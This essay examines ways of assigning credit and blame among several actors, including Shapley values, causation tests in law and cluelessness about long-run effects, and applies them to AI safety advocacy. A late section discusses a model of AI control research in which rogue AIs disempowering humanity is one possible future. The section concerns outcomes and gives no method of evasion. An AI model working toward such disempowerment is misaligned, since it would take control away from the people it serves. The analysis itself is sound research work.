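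However, rewarding agents for the difference they make can also leave them stuck in a bad arrangement. In an example from Marden and Roughgarden, there are three sites. The first two are each worth 1 with one agent and about 1.41 with two, and the third is worth 0.41. The first agent can choose the first or second site, and the second agent can choose the second or third. The best arrangement puts one agent at each of the first two sites, for a total of 2. But if the first agent is at the second site and the second agent is at the third, the total is 1.41. The second agent has no reason to move to the second site, because it would add 0.41 there, the same as it adds now. With Shapley rewards, it would get half of 1.41, or about 0.7, so it moves, and the first agent then leaves for the empty first site. If additional agents bring diminishing returns, Shapley rewards guarantee at least half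 of the best possible total.

Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, proved a more general limit. A reward rule can't guarantee that the best arrangement is stable if it uses only local information, works for systems of any size, and makes the rewards add up to the total. Sempere's claim is therefore false in general, partly because Shapley values add up to the total, which is the property that makes them attractive for sharing credit. Sempere is still right that people who each maximise their own impact can end up with a poor result.

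### When others have already decided

Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now do 15 units of good by completing it or 10 by funding her own project. If she compares her Shapley share of the joint project, 7.5 units, with the 10 units from her own, she will fund her own, and the world will lose 5 units.

A commenter on the post raised this case, drawing on Parfit's arguments about the miners, and suggested a compromise in which Alice treats settled choices as background and shares credit only with people whose decisions are still open. Bob's choice also counts as settled if he hasn't paid yet but certainly will because his family loves the charity.

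Defenders of the Shapley value answered that Alice had miscalculated her share. Alone she could do 10 units of good, while Bob's payment would do none without hers. Her share of the completed project is therefore ½ × 10 + ½ × 15 = 12.5, which is more than 10. They also pointed out that large funders deal with each other every year and adjust their giving in response, so few decisions are final. And if Alice always completes whatever others have started, Bob can control where her money goes by committing early to his favourite cause.

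These last two replies are good reasons for Alice to think about how Bob will behave next year, but a with-and-without comparison that covers next year already includes those effects. If Bob can't change his mind and nobody will learn from what Alice does, she should complete the project.

Another objection is that the Shapley value can give someone credit for making things worse. Suppose a bystander at an accident pushes the paramedics aside and performs CPR, and the patient survives with a damaged spine. If saving the patient is worth 100 and the injury subtracts 20, the bystander made things worse by 20, because the paramedics would have saved the patient without the injury. But he would have done 80 units of good if no paramedics had been there, so his Shapley value is ½ × 80 + ½ × (80 − 100) = +30. If he would have received no credit for standing back, he gets more credit by interfering.

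The correction to Alice's share works here too. The bystander could have saved the patient alone, whether or not he stands back now, so standing back earns him ½ × 80 + ½ × (100 − 100) = 40, which is better than 30. The calculation now correctly favors standing back, but it also gives him 40 units of credit for watching.

This correction also makes the Shapley value unnecessary for such decisions. The total for all the actors appears only once in an actor's formula, with a weight of 1/n. If the actor's choice changes that total and no other coalition's value, the choice that maximises the actor's share also maximises the total. The with-and-without comparison leads to the same choice with much less arithmetic.

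The ten people with copies of GPT-2 show when each method is useful. Suppose each would gain 500,000 units by releasing a copy. If nine have already done so, the tenth adds 500,000 units and does no further damage. But if nobody has released a copy yet, and all ten do so because they assume the others will, they gain 5 million units and do 10 million units of damage. Someone who expects to bear a tenth of the blame would refuse, because 1 million units of damage outweighs a gain of 500,000. The ten would do better still to talk to each other and agree not to release the model. Anyone who is fairly sure that a stranger will release it anyway still has a hard decision.

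### Who counts as an actor

The shares depend on which contributors the evaluator lists. Sempere imagines that saving a life takes a malaria charity, an organization that recommends it, a philosopher who makes such giving popular, and a donor with $5,000. All four are necessary, so the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life. If the evaluator lists a hundred necessary people, the donor's share falls to a hundredth. An AI safety campaign could look much less effective than a rival because the evaluator had researched its contributors more thoroughly.

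The Shapley value gives credit to every necessary actor, including some who deserve none. Suppose a law passes only because a careless company causes an AI accident and advocates then campaign about it. The company and the campaign were both necessary, so each gets half the credit for the law. Most people would leave the company out, perhaps because it never wanted the law, but the formula has no rule for doing so.

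The result also depends on how the evaluator groups the actors. In a made-up example from Sempere, an Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, which raises the figure to 35%. The charity's share is half of the additional 500,000 vaccinations, at a cost of 40 cents each. But if the evaluator counts the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to an eleventh, or about 45,000 vaccinations, and the cost rises to $2.20 each. The charity still looks far better than the agencies, which spend about $17 per vaccination, but regrouping could easily reverse a closer comparison.

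Merging actors can also reduce blame. If five of the ten people who released GPT-2 had worked for one organisation, there would be six actors instead of ten. The organisation would be blamed for a sixth of the damage, whereas its five employees, counted separately, would together be blamed for half.

Opponents cause a harder problem. Suppose a campaign would do 10 units of good if nobody resisted, but an industry lobby fights back and the world ends up 5 units worse off. If the evaluator counts the lobby's response as an effect of the campaign, the campaign's value is −5. If the lobby is an actor in its own right, and would have done nothing without a campaign to fight, the shares are:

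campaign = ½ × 10 + ½ × (−5) = +2.5

lobby = ½ × 0 + ½ × (−5 − 10) = −7.5

The second calculation may be a fair way to divide blame, because the lobby chose to fight. A funder who can predict the fight should use the first, because funding the campaign will also provoke the lobby's opposition.

### Unobserved coalitions and ranges

The Shapley value requires an evaluator to imagine many worlds that never existed, while the with-and-without comparison requires only one. Three actors can form seven coalitions and ten can form 1,023, but only the coalition that includes everybody actually acted. Even that coalition's value depends on what would have happened if nobody had acted. For large groups, a computer can approximate the formula by sampling coalitions, but someone still has to estimate what each sampled coalition would have done.

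An evaluator who can't defend an exact value for each coalition can use a range of values instead and calculate a range for each actor's share. Raising a coalition's value raises its members' shares and lowers everyone else's. To find an actor's lowest possible share, the evaluator therefore uses the lowest value for every coalition that includes the actor and the highest value for every other coalition. Reversing these choices gives the actor's highest possible share.

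Suppose everyone accepts that the AI law was worth 15. Together, the drafters and lobbyists would have achieved between 9 and 15 without the petitioners, and the drafters and petitioners would have achieved between 3 and 9 without the lobbyists. The petitioners' lowest share is (1/6 × 3) + (1/3 × (15 − 15)) = 0.5, and their highest is (1/6 × 9) + (1/3 × (15 − 9)) = 3.5.

| Group | Lowest share | Highest share |
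| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafters | 7 | 9 |
| Lobbyists | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Petitioners | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The groups can't all get their highest shares at once, because the shares must add up to 15. In this case the drafters get the largest share whatever the true values are, and the lobbyists never get less than the petitioners. But if the petition may have annoyed legislators, the drafters and lobbyists might have achieved as much as 18 without it. The petitioners' lowest share would then be −0.5, and the evaluator could no longer tell whether they helped.

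### Dividing legal damages

Legal scholars and economists have used the Shapley value more narrowly, to divide a known loss among people who caused it together. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) define a coalition's value as the damage its members would have caused without the others. They look for divisions to which no group of wrongdoers could object, where every group pays at least the damage it would have caused alone and at most the damage it added to what the others would have caused without it.

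Their later paper applies this to injuries that follow one another. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), a woman with a leg weakened by polio fell in the forecourt of the bank where she worked. Her hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The English Court of Appeal put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and from the amputation at £112,008. The bank alone would have caused only the damage from the fall, and the hospital alone would have caused none, because without the fall she would not have been its patient.

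The ordinary Shapley value divides the second part equally, so the bank would pay £109,949 and the hospital £56,004. The court thought the hospital was much more responsible for the amputation, so it assigned 75% of that part to the hospital and 25% to the bank. The bank had to pay £81,947 and the hospital £84,006. Ferey and Dehez point out that this is a weighted Shapley value, in which actors with more fault take a larger share of the damage they caused together. They find the same logic in the Third Restatement's advice to divide damage first by causation and then by responsibility.

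An evaluator could do the same with a bad AI law. Suppose advocates draft a bill that would do 4 units of harm, and a lobby inserts a clause that does another 6. With equal weights, the advocates are responsible for 7 units and the lobby for 3. If the lobby was three times as much at fault for the clause as the advocates, the advocates are responsible for 5.5 units and the lobby for 4.5. People who dispute the split can then see whether they disagree about the harm or about the fault.

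When each act alone would have been enough, as with the two fires, no division can satisfy everyone. Each fire would have done all the damage alone, so each person who started one should pay for all of it. But neither fire added anything to the damage from the other, so neither person should pay at all. The Shapley value still divides the loss equally. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* likewise favours it for dividing compensation among companies that fixed prices together, partly because two companies whose participation had identical effects should pay the same. (That paper derives the rule from legal principles that match Shapley's conditions.)

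A fair division may still give people the wrong incentives. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that charging the first wrongdoer for all the damage, and the second for the part they added, can be the best way to prevent successive injuries. The payments then exceed the loss, which violates the efficiency condition.

Their model also excludes offsetting benefits, which advocacy nearly always has. Because the Shapley value is additive, an evaluator can include them by dividing the benefits and harms separately, then subtracting each group's share of the harm from its share of the benefit. In the first example, the drafters, lobbyists and petitioners had shares of 8, 5 and 2 in the good that the law did. If the law also did 6 units of harm that required all three groups, each would bear 2, and their net shares would be 6, 3 and 0.

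## One campaign judged by three methods

Suppose two advocacy groups, A and B, campaign for the same AI bill. Either group could get it passed alone, and the bill does 10 units of good. But two campaigns at once look like a takeover, so companies organise against the movement, and that opposition does 4 units of harm.

| Who campaigns | Total |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | +10 |
| B only | +10 |
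| Both | +6 |

Both groups go ahead, and the movement as a whole does 6 units of good. Without A, B would have got the bill passed and nobody would have organised against it, so the difference A made is 6 − 10 = −4. The same is true of B. A's Shapley value, its average contribution over both orders of joining, is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = +3, and so is B's. Under the NESS test, which looks for a necessary part of a sufficient set of conditions, both groups caused the bill to pass. Both also caused the opposition, and here the but-for test gives the same result, because the companies would not have organised if either group had stayed quiet.

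A critic of A could therefore quote −4 and A's fundraiser could quote +3, and neither would have made an arithmetical mistake.

### Why the verdicts are compatible

The −4 compares two campaigns with one, while the +6 compares two campaigns with none. The first campaign adds 10 and the second takes away 4, whichever group we call the second. Each group's difference includes all the harm from the opposition and none of the good from the bill, so the two differences add up to −8 even though the movement did good overall. The Shapley value splits both effects equally, giving each group 5 for the bill and −2 for the opposition.

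Parfit explained in his 1988 draft how something can be true of each person but not of the group. When I ask what I should do, your act is part of my circumstances, but when we ask what we should do, neither act is fixed because we could change both. A and B each made things worse, given what the other did, but together they made things better than if both had stayed silent.

The movement's members still did worse than they could have, since one campaign would have been worth 10. Saying that the movement did net good is therefore a poor defence of how they ran it.

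### A group that helps but gets a negative share

The signs can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose A runs a frightening publicity campaign and B drafts careful legislation. With only A's campaign, panicked legislators pass a crude law that does 10 units of harm. With only B's draft, nothing happens. With both, legislators pass a law that does 2 units of good.

Given B's draft, A's campaign made a difference of +2. But A's Shapley value is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 2 = −4, and B's is ½ × 0 + ½ × 12 = +6. Under the NESS test, both groups caused the law that passed, and neither caused the crude law's harm, because that law never existed.

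Whether −4 is a fair score for A depends on what A knew, which the Shapley value doesn't take into account. If legislators already had B's draft, the crude law was never a serious danger, and it seems wrong to hold it against A. If A started a panic without checking whether anyone had a decent bill ready, A was reckless and got lucky.

### When A doesn't know what B will do

Suppose B acts with probability p, whatever A does. In the crowded campaign, where both groups lobby for the same bill, the difference A should expect to make is:

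10 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 10 − 14p

This is negative when p is above about 0.71. With the publicity campaign and the draft, the expected difference is −10 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 12p − 10, which is positive only when p is above about 0.83.

| Chance that B acts | A's expected difference, crowded campaign | A's expected difference, publicity and draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +10 | −10 |
| 0.25 | +6.5 | −7 |
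| 0.5 | +3 | −4 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −2.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | −4 | +2 |

At p = 0.5 the expected differences equal A's Shapley values. Two actors can join in only two orders, and B is already there in one of them, so averaging over the orders is the same as giving B a 50% chance of acting. The Shapley value is therefore a good forecast for someone who has no idea whether B will act. But if B has hired its staff and announced a launch date, p may be 0.95, and A should then expect to do 3.3 units of harm, compared with a Shapley value of 3 units of good.

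With more actors, the built-in assumption is stranger. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) points out that the Shapley value treats every possible number of earlier joiners as equally likely. Among six organisations, the chance that all five others have joined is then one in six, the same as the chance that none has. If each of the five tossed a coin, it would be one in 32. (Coin tosses give a different measure, the Banzhaf value.)

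When six organisations lobby for a law that needs only five of them, each has a Shapley value of a sixth of the law's value, or about 17%. An organisation is decisive only if exactly four of the other five take part. If each of those five is 90% likely to take part, independently of the rest, the chance of that is 33%. If each is 99% likely, it is 5%. So the Shapley value could be half the right forecast or more than three times that forecast.

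When people vote one after another in random order, a voter is pivotal if their vote settles the result. *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value* (Kurz and Napel, 2018) shows that a voter's Shapley value equals their chance of being pivotal in every such vote only if the probability of any pattern of votes depends on how many people vote yes and not on who they are. A legislature with known supporters and opponents fails that condition. Even a pivotal voter may make no difference, since someone voting later might have settled the result the same way.

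So far B's choice has not depended on A's, but it often does. Let q be the chance that B campaigns if A does, and r the chance that B campaigns if A stays out. In the crowded campaign, A's expected impact is:

(10 − 4q) − 10r

If B is 90% likely to campaign either way, A's impact is −2.6, as in the table. If A announces its plans early, even in a single email, and B's chance of campaigning falls to 10%, A's impact becomes 10 − 0.4 − 9 = +0.6.

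*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a measure with the same form: the expected result when an actor takes part minus the expected result when it doesn't. The paper shows that no choice of probabilities lets us interpret the Shapley value in general as a measure of this kind. The proposed measure can use real data, such as past votes, but it captures how much we learn from an actor's choice, which may differ from how much the actor changed. A tiny group that joins only campaigns that are about to win would score highly without affecting the results. A funder needs q and r to describe how B would respond to A, which a record of who usually campaigns together doesn't establish.

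### Which method for which purpose

A group choosing its next action should use the expected difference, based on its best estimate of what others will do and how they will respond. If A joined B to get a Shapley value of +3, A would repeat the third vaccine team's mistake and reduce the total from 10 to 6.

People coordinating a movement can compare the four totals and pick a row in which only one group campaigns, so they don't need to score anyone. If A and B can't talk and must both follow the same rule, their best option is for each to campaign with probability 5/7, which gives an average total of about 7.1. Talking to each other would raise that by about 2.9 units, nearly half of what the movement achieved when both campaigned.

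The NESS test is a good place to start when judging responsibility because it identifies who caused the bill and, separately, who caused the opposition. If someone has to pay for a harm, the Shapley value can then divide the cost among those who caused it, weighted for fault if necessary, as in Ferey and Dehez's treatment of damages.

The Shapley value is also a reasonable basis for rewarding past work. A funder with a prize pool equal to the good done would give A and B 3 units each. Paying each group for the difference it made would mean paying nobody for a worthwhile campaign, and paying each for the whole bill would cost 20. But once groups know the rule, it affects what they do. If each expects 3 for campaigning and nothing for standing aside, both will campaign again next year. The funder would do better to reward both groups when one stands aside for the other, at 5 units each out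 of 10. (That would also tempt people to threaten campaigns they never meant to run.)

### How the choice of test affects how careful people are

The but-for test can leave two reckless groups with no reason to be careful. The NESS test and the Shapley value both remove this problem. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) explains the problem using two firms that can each pollute a river. If one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1 unit, and each firm can avoid polluting at a cost of 49. Both should avoid it, since together they would spend 98 to save fish worth 100.

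Under the but-for test, if both firms pollute, each is liable only for the 30 fish that would have lived without its pollution. Paying 30 is cheaper than spending 49, so both may go on polluting, even though a firm that polluted alone would have to pay 70.

Under the Shapley value, each firm pays ½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50, which is just enough to make it stop. Under the NESS test, both firms caused the deaths, so the owner of the fish can recover all 100, or 50 from each if they split it equally. An unequal split would also work, because if the firms pay 100 between them, at least one pays more than 49 and would save money by being careful. Lando and Schweizer call this the compensation principle. If the payments cover the whole harm, injurers acting at the same time won't keep to a wasteful arrangement, however many of them there are.

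The but-for test fails here because the two firms' harms overlap, so the charges add up to only 60. It works well when a harm needs both parties. In the crowded campaign, each group would be charged with all 4 units of harm from the opposition, which gives each one ample reason to consider that harm.

The two better tests can also give opposite verdicts. Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse who carelessly forgets to give it. The patient survives but gets sicker without treatment. Under the NESS test, the nurse caused the illness and the doctor caused nothing. If death is a loss of 10 and the illness a loss of 1, the doctor's Shapley value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 units of harm and the nurse's is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−9) = −4, so the doctor should pay. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value partly because it holds the doctor liable,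 since a doctor can't count on a nurse forgetting the drug. An advocacy group that writes a disastrous bill is in the doctor's position if the bill fails only because an ally lobbies for it badly.

Lando and Schweizer acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the costs of holding too many people liable. Dillbary (2016) argues in *Causation Actually* that broad tests of causation reduce care and lead to more accidents, and wants a larger role for the but-for test. When many people share the liability for one harm, each share shrinks as more people join in. Suppose ten people each gain 2 units from carelessness and together do 10 units of harm. Each owes 1 unit in damages, so each still gains by being careless. Dillbary thinks such outcomes are often efficient, and in this example the total gain of 20 units exceeds the harm of 10. Dillbary therefore disagrees with Lando and Schweizer less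 than it seems, because they assume that the care the law demands is worth its cost.

Advocates blamed for a backlash usually lose reputation and grants rather than pay damages. A funder applies the but-for test to them if it excuses every group whose absence would not have changed the backlash.

### The case for using one method throughout

*Shapley values* recommends using the Shapley value for everything, and *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* adds a political reason for doing so. Funders who count only the difference they make start trying to get others to spend money instead of working with them. This is a real danger, but a with-and-without comparison can include how partners will react, as with Alice and Bob.

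A better argument for using only the with-and-without comparison comes from *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post. It considers four people who can each save fifty lives alone or join a mission that needs all four and saves a hundred. If each claims a hundred lives for joining, it seems they will all join and save a hundred people instead of two hundred. The post replies that each has misjudged what would happen if they didn't join. The mission would fail, and the other three would presumably save fifty people each. Joining is best only if the other three will turn up regardless, in which case it saves a hundred people instead of fifty.

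The post attacked the philosopher Leif Wenar, who had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for a life saved by a bed net when the child's mother chose to use it. A reader objected that Wenar was discussing how to share credit, not how to decide what to do. But a defender of the single method can answer that giving credit is also an act. On this view, a funder awarding a prize should ask what difference the prize will make, and use Shapley shares only when dividing the money that way does the most good.

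Blame may not need a separate test either. Parfit thought it should depend on what people intended and had reason to expect. If A had good reason to think B was only 20% likely to campaign, the expected difference from A's campaign was +7.2 and A did nothing wrong, even though it made things worse by 4. If A knew that B was 90% likely to campaign, it should not have campaigned. Neither judgment requires deciding who caused the opposition. Petersson (2004) disagrees in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, holding that an act can be wrong because of its causal link to a particular harm even when it added nothing to that harm.

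The single method seems right about decisions and mostly right about blame. It is harder to use when A and B are each guessing what the other will do, because p then depends on what B thinks A will do. Parfit observed that people often solve such problems by choosing whatever option stands out, but that when nothing does, success is "mere luck". The method is also hard to use for rewards, because an outsider can't check what A believed about B, and A will always report having thought that B was unlikely to act. Outsiders can at least investigate the totals in the four rows.

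In *shapley values ii*, Sempere (2020) outlines an impossibility theorem according to which no rule for attributing value can have every desirable property.

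## Whether to judge at all when consequences cannot be foreseen

In the example of groups A and B, anyone who knew the four totals could say whether the movement did good. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can estimate such totals for a real campaign, even roughly. A law that affects who controls AI might have effects for centuries, including some that nobody alive has imagined. If they are right, perhaps we should suspend judgment about whether the campaign is net-positive or net-negative.

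### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves begins with the trivial act of helping an old lady across the road. This delays both people slightly for the rest of the day, and they in turn delay others. If one of those people conceives a child that day, a few seconds' difference will almost certainly mean a different child. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a result of the help. These effects are likely to matter far more than the help itself.

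The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out. Suppose each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit. After 100 effects, the total will be about 8 units from zero on average, and after 10,000, about 80. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

The effects can still cancel out in expectation. Helping her might lead to the birth of a tyrant, and walking past might lead to the birth of a great doctor, but as far as anyone knows the reverse is just as likely. The unforeseeable effects of both acts then have the same expected value, so the foreseeable benefit decides between them.

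This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give conflicting answers. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the probability that it is red could be one in two if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", or one in ten if they are ten different colours. Greaves thinks this problem is much less serious for acts like helping the old lady than critics have supposed.

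The principle doesn't apply in cases of complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to expect good effects and quite different reasons to expect bad ones. For example, a public warning about AI might win votes for a safety law, but it might also draw talented people into building AI. These possibilities aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Even if her distinction holds, most AI safety advocacy involves complex cluelessness.

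### The argument from unawareness

Unawareness means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or understanding them too vaguely to judge how good or bad they would be. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. They might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence, because the benefits of modern science had never occurred to them.

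Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, argues that we are in such a bad position that concern for everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live, can't justify preferring any action to any other. The argument has three premises:

- Normative: to prefer an action for its overall consequences, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
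- Conceptual: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting that idealised self to favour either action, or to call them equal.
- Empirical: our understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

Rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. The argument doesn't favour inaction either, since doing nothing also has unknown effects. If the argument succeeds, it equally undermines critics who say a campaign made the whole future worse and campaigners who say it made it better.

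Past mistakes are part of the evidence for the empirical premise. In *AMA*, a July 2026 question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni suggested that many people who care about animals once thought it was clearly good to persuade others to eat less beef, then realised that people might eat smaller animals instead, which would mean killing many more animals. One participant said that early warnings about AI were a poor example of the same thing, because people had discussed the danger of drawing attention to AI for years, so the advocates had misjudged a risk they knew about. DiGiovanni replied that people had known about the risk only vaguely, and gave it too little weight because they hadn't thought through the specific ways it could happen.

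That dispute affects how pessimistic we should be. Estimating known risks more carefully can help if advocates mostly misjudge those risks, but it won't help much if the decisive risks are ones they haven't imagined.

### Better under every assignment

DiGiovanni models this lack of knowledge with imprecise probabilities, which represent someone's beliefs with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Suppose a law will do 10 units of good if regulators apply it well and 10 units of harm if they don't. If the probability that they apply it well is p, the law's expected value is 20p − 10. An evaluator who can't justify choosing one figure over another between 0.4 and 0.7 keeps all of them, so the expected value ranges from −2 to +4.

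The evidence supports the midpoint, 0.55, no better than 0.45. The evaluator would report an expected value of +1 using 0.55 and −1 using 0.45.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni proposes that one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every admissible assignment, meaning every one the evaluator can't reasonably exclude. If each option does better under some of these assignments, the two are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. If the law and no law were equally good, adding 1 unit of benefit to the law would make it better. Here, the extra unit only changes the range to −1 to +5, so the two remain incomparable.

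Options can be comparable even when their ranges overlap. Suppose a second version of the law costs 1 unit more to administer and is otherwise identical. Its range of −3 to +3 overlaps with the first version's range of −2 to +4, but it is worse by 1 whatever p is. In the first numerical example, the milder campaign likewise beat the loud one at every level of harm the opposition might do.

The rule does little to favor safe options. Suppose a research project is worth +1 under every assignment. It is better than doing nothing, but it isn't better than the law, which is worth up to +4 under some assignments, so the rule permits a funder to choose either the project or the law. Displacement can also make a safe project doubtful. If the research group hires away the only people who could get the law passed, the project's impact is 1 minus the value of the lost law, so it could be anywhere from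 −3 to +3.

### DiGiovanni's model of an AI safety intervention

DiGiovanni applies the rule to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have harmful goals. The model divides the long-term future into four possibilities. In three of them, rogue AIs, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans fix their values permanently and start to colonise space. The fourth is a catch-all for everything else. The net effect of the research is:

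sum over the four futures of (change in that future's probability × its value)

| Future | Change in its probability | Its value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogue AIs | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The research might lower the chance that rogue AIs disempower humanity by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 point, for example by making AI companies complacent. The value of each outcome is uncertain because a future run by rogue AIs or by humans could be better or worse than people expect. DiGiovanni says that the numbers come "out of thin air" and that nobody has good reason to choose narrower ranges.

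Suppose the research lowers the probability of the rogue-AI future by 0.02. It raises the probability of the benevolent future by 0.01, the malevolent one by 0.001 and the catch-all by 0.009. Let the rogue-AI future be worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and the catch-all 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the net effect is:

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058

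If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the net effect is −0.0122. The net effect is zero if that future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue-AI future, because only half of the probability the research takes from rogue AIs goes to benevolent humans.

Two other pairs of assumptions also give opposite signs:

| What differs within the pair | Better case | Worse case |
| --- | --- | --- |
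| Value of the benevolent future | 2: total +0.0058 | 0.2: total −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of the rogue-AI future | −0.005: total +0.0005 | +0.005: total −0.0045 |
| Where the probability taken from rogue AIs goes | All to benevolent humans: total +0.0010 | A fifth to benevolent humans, the rest to the catch-all: total −0.0003 |

The first pair concerns what DiGiovanni calls outcome robustness, or whether the outcome people are aiming for would be better. The other two concern implementation robustness, or whether an effort moves that outcome in the intended direction without causing larger side effects. An advocacy group could fail on either count. It might succeed in limiting advanced AI to a few companies, but concentrated power might turn out to be the greater danger. Or it might be right that companies need to test their models more carefully, but provoke a backlash that leads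 them to test less.

An evaluator with these ranges can't determine the sign, but the model doesn't show that everyone should use ranges this wide. Someone confident that a benevolent human future would be at least 1.5 times as good as the best rogue-AI future could exclude the worse case in the first row. A campaigner who mainly wants to stop AI from killing people alive today can leave most of the speculation about space colonies out of the calculation.

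### Objections and DiGiovanni's answers

Greaves and MacAskill treat unawareness as a form of ordinary uncertainty. We already make decisions without knowing which of the possibilities we have considered will occur. We can add a catch-all state for everything we haven't thought of, estimate its probability and value, and calculate expected value as usual. Acting on our current estimates isn't irrational just because learning more might change them. We can also compare the options we know, even though the best option may be one that nobody has thought of.

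DiGiovanni answers that under ordinary uncertainty, such as a coin toss, we can at least specify the outcomes we are weighing, but nobody can specify the contents of the catch-all well enough to justify giving it a particular value. This is a good reason to doubt any single figure for the catch-all, but it doesn't tell us how wide the range should be. Greaves and MacAskill think that reasonable ranges would still favour AI safety work, and that it would be "overly pessimistic" to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how it could backfire. Much of the disagreement is about these ranges, which no formula will settle.

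A simpler reply, that unknown benefits and harms cancel out in expectation, seems to work for the old lady but may not work for advocacy. DiGiovanni's example is campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, AI systems that might have feelings. Suppose campaigners realise that public sympathy could help dangerous AIs take over. That should probably change their view of the harms they still haven't thought of, but it is unclear how much or even in which direction. They then have no reason to think the unknown effects still balance, even if they seemed to before.

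A commenter on DiGiovanni's post saw this as good news, since anyone who knows which way their estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence points in several directions and that its overall direction is unclear. That seems right. A known benefit of 0.1 would decide the matter if the remaining effect were 0, but not if that effect could be anywhere between −5 and +5.

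Many people say we should act on our best guess because we have to do something. DiGiovanni agrees that we have to choose, but says this gives us no impartial reason to prefer one option over another. Defenders of best guesses add that our intuitions are probably at least slightly better than chance, as forecasts of world politics have been. DiGiovanni replies that success at near-term forecasting is only weak evidence that our intuitions about the whole future are reliable, and that those intuitions may be systematically biased. People who like to intervene, for example, may think more readily of reasons why intervening would help.

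Another objection is that ordinary decisions also involve things nobody has thought of, yet we don't suspend judgment about all of them. DiGiovanni answers that options become incomparable only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. In everyday life we usually understand how things work and have succeeded in similar cases before, so such choices rarely affect the verdict. AI policy over the next few years only partly resembles these everyday cases. Experiments show that constituents' calls can win legislators' votes, for instance, but nobody has much experience of regulating very advanced AI.

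People who refuse to compare options can also end up worse off through a series of choices. An advocate who considers two campaigns incomparable may be willing to switch from the first to the second, and then from the second to a slightly worse version of the first. DiGiovanni replies that this objection depends on the assumption that earlier decisions shouldn't affect later ones, and finds that assumption much less plausible than the normative premise. An advocate who remembers the original campaign can refuse the second switch.

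Another option is bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. Suppose a safety law would prevent 3 units of harm from accidents in the next decade and have unknown later effects worth anything from −50 to +50. With the later effects set aside, the law is worth +3. But suppose those later effects include a predictable loss of 5 units from slower medical research. An evaluator who counts that loss separately values the law at −2, while one who groups it with the other later effects ignores it and still values the law at +3. DiGiovanni objects that such groupings seem arbitrary. Bracketing therefore needs a principled way to separate effects, and it tends to favour work with short-term benefits.

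An essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument, with DiGiovanni among the judges, attracted 76 entries. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) announced the winners. One of the two second-placed essays defended a kind of bracketing that considers each affected person separately. The other, by Magnus Vinding, argued for degrees of preference, because under DiGiovanni's rule two options can be incomparable even if all but one of the probability assignments favour the same option.

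Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay that accepted imprecise probabilities but argued that we can still use them to rule out some options. Suppose two campaigns are worth +10 and −10 under one probability assignment and −10 and +10 under another, while a third option is worth −1 under both. The third option can't be ranked against either campaign, but it is worse than tossing a coin to choose between them, which has an expected value of 0 under both assignments. This method eliminates options that are never best, but it can still leave a funder with two campaigns that might each do great harm. The judges decided not to award a larger prize of up to $50,000.

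### Karnofsky's odds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked Karnofsky whether a well-defined AI safety project could be 60% likely to do good, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought the odds of a good effect on the very long-term future were "worse than 51/49", though slightly better than even. He still called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it.

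Karnofsky's examples included technical research as well as politics. A promising way to make AI safe might draw researchers away from a better one, or reassure people too much. Someone might do net harm just by annoying the wrong person. He thought net harm was more likely in AI than in global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. In AI, whatever a group wants, some coalition is usually working for the exact opposite.

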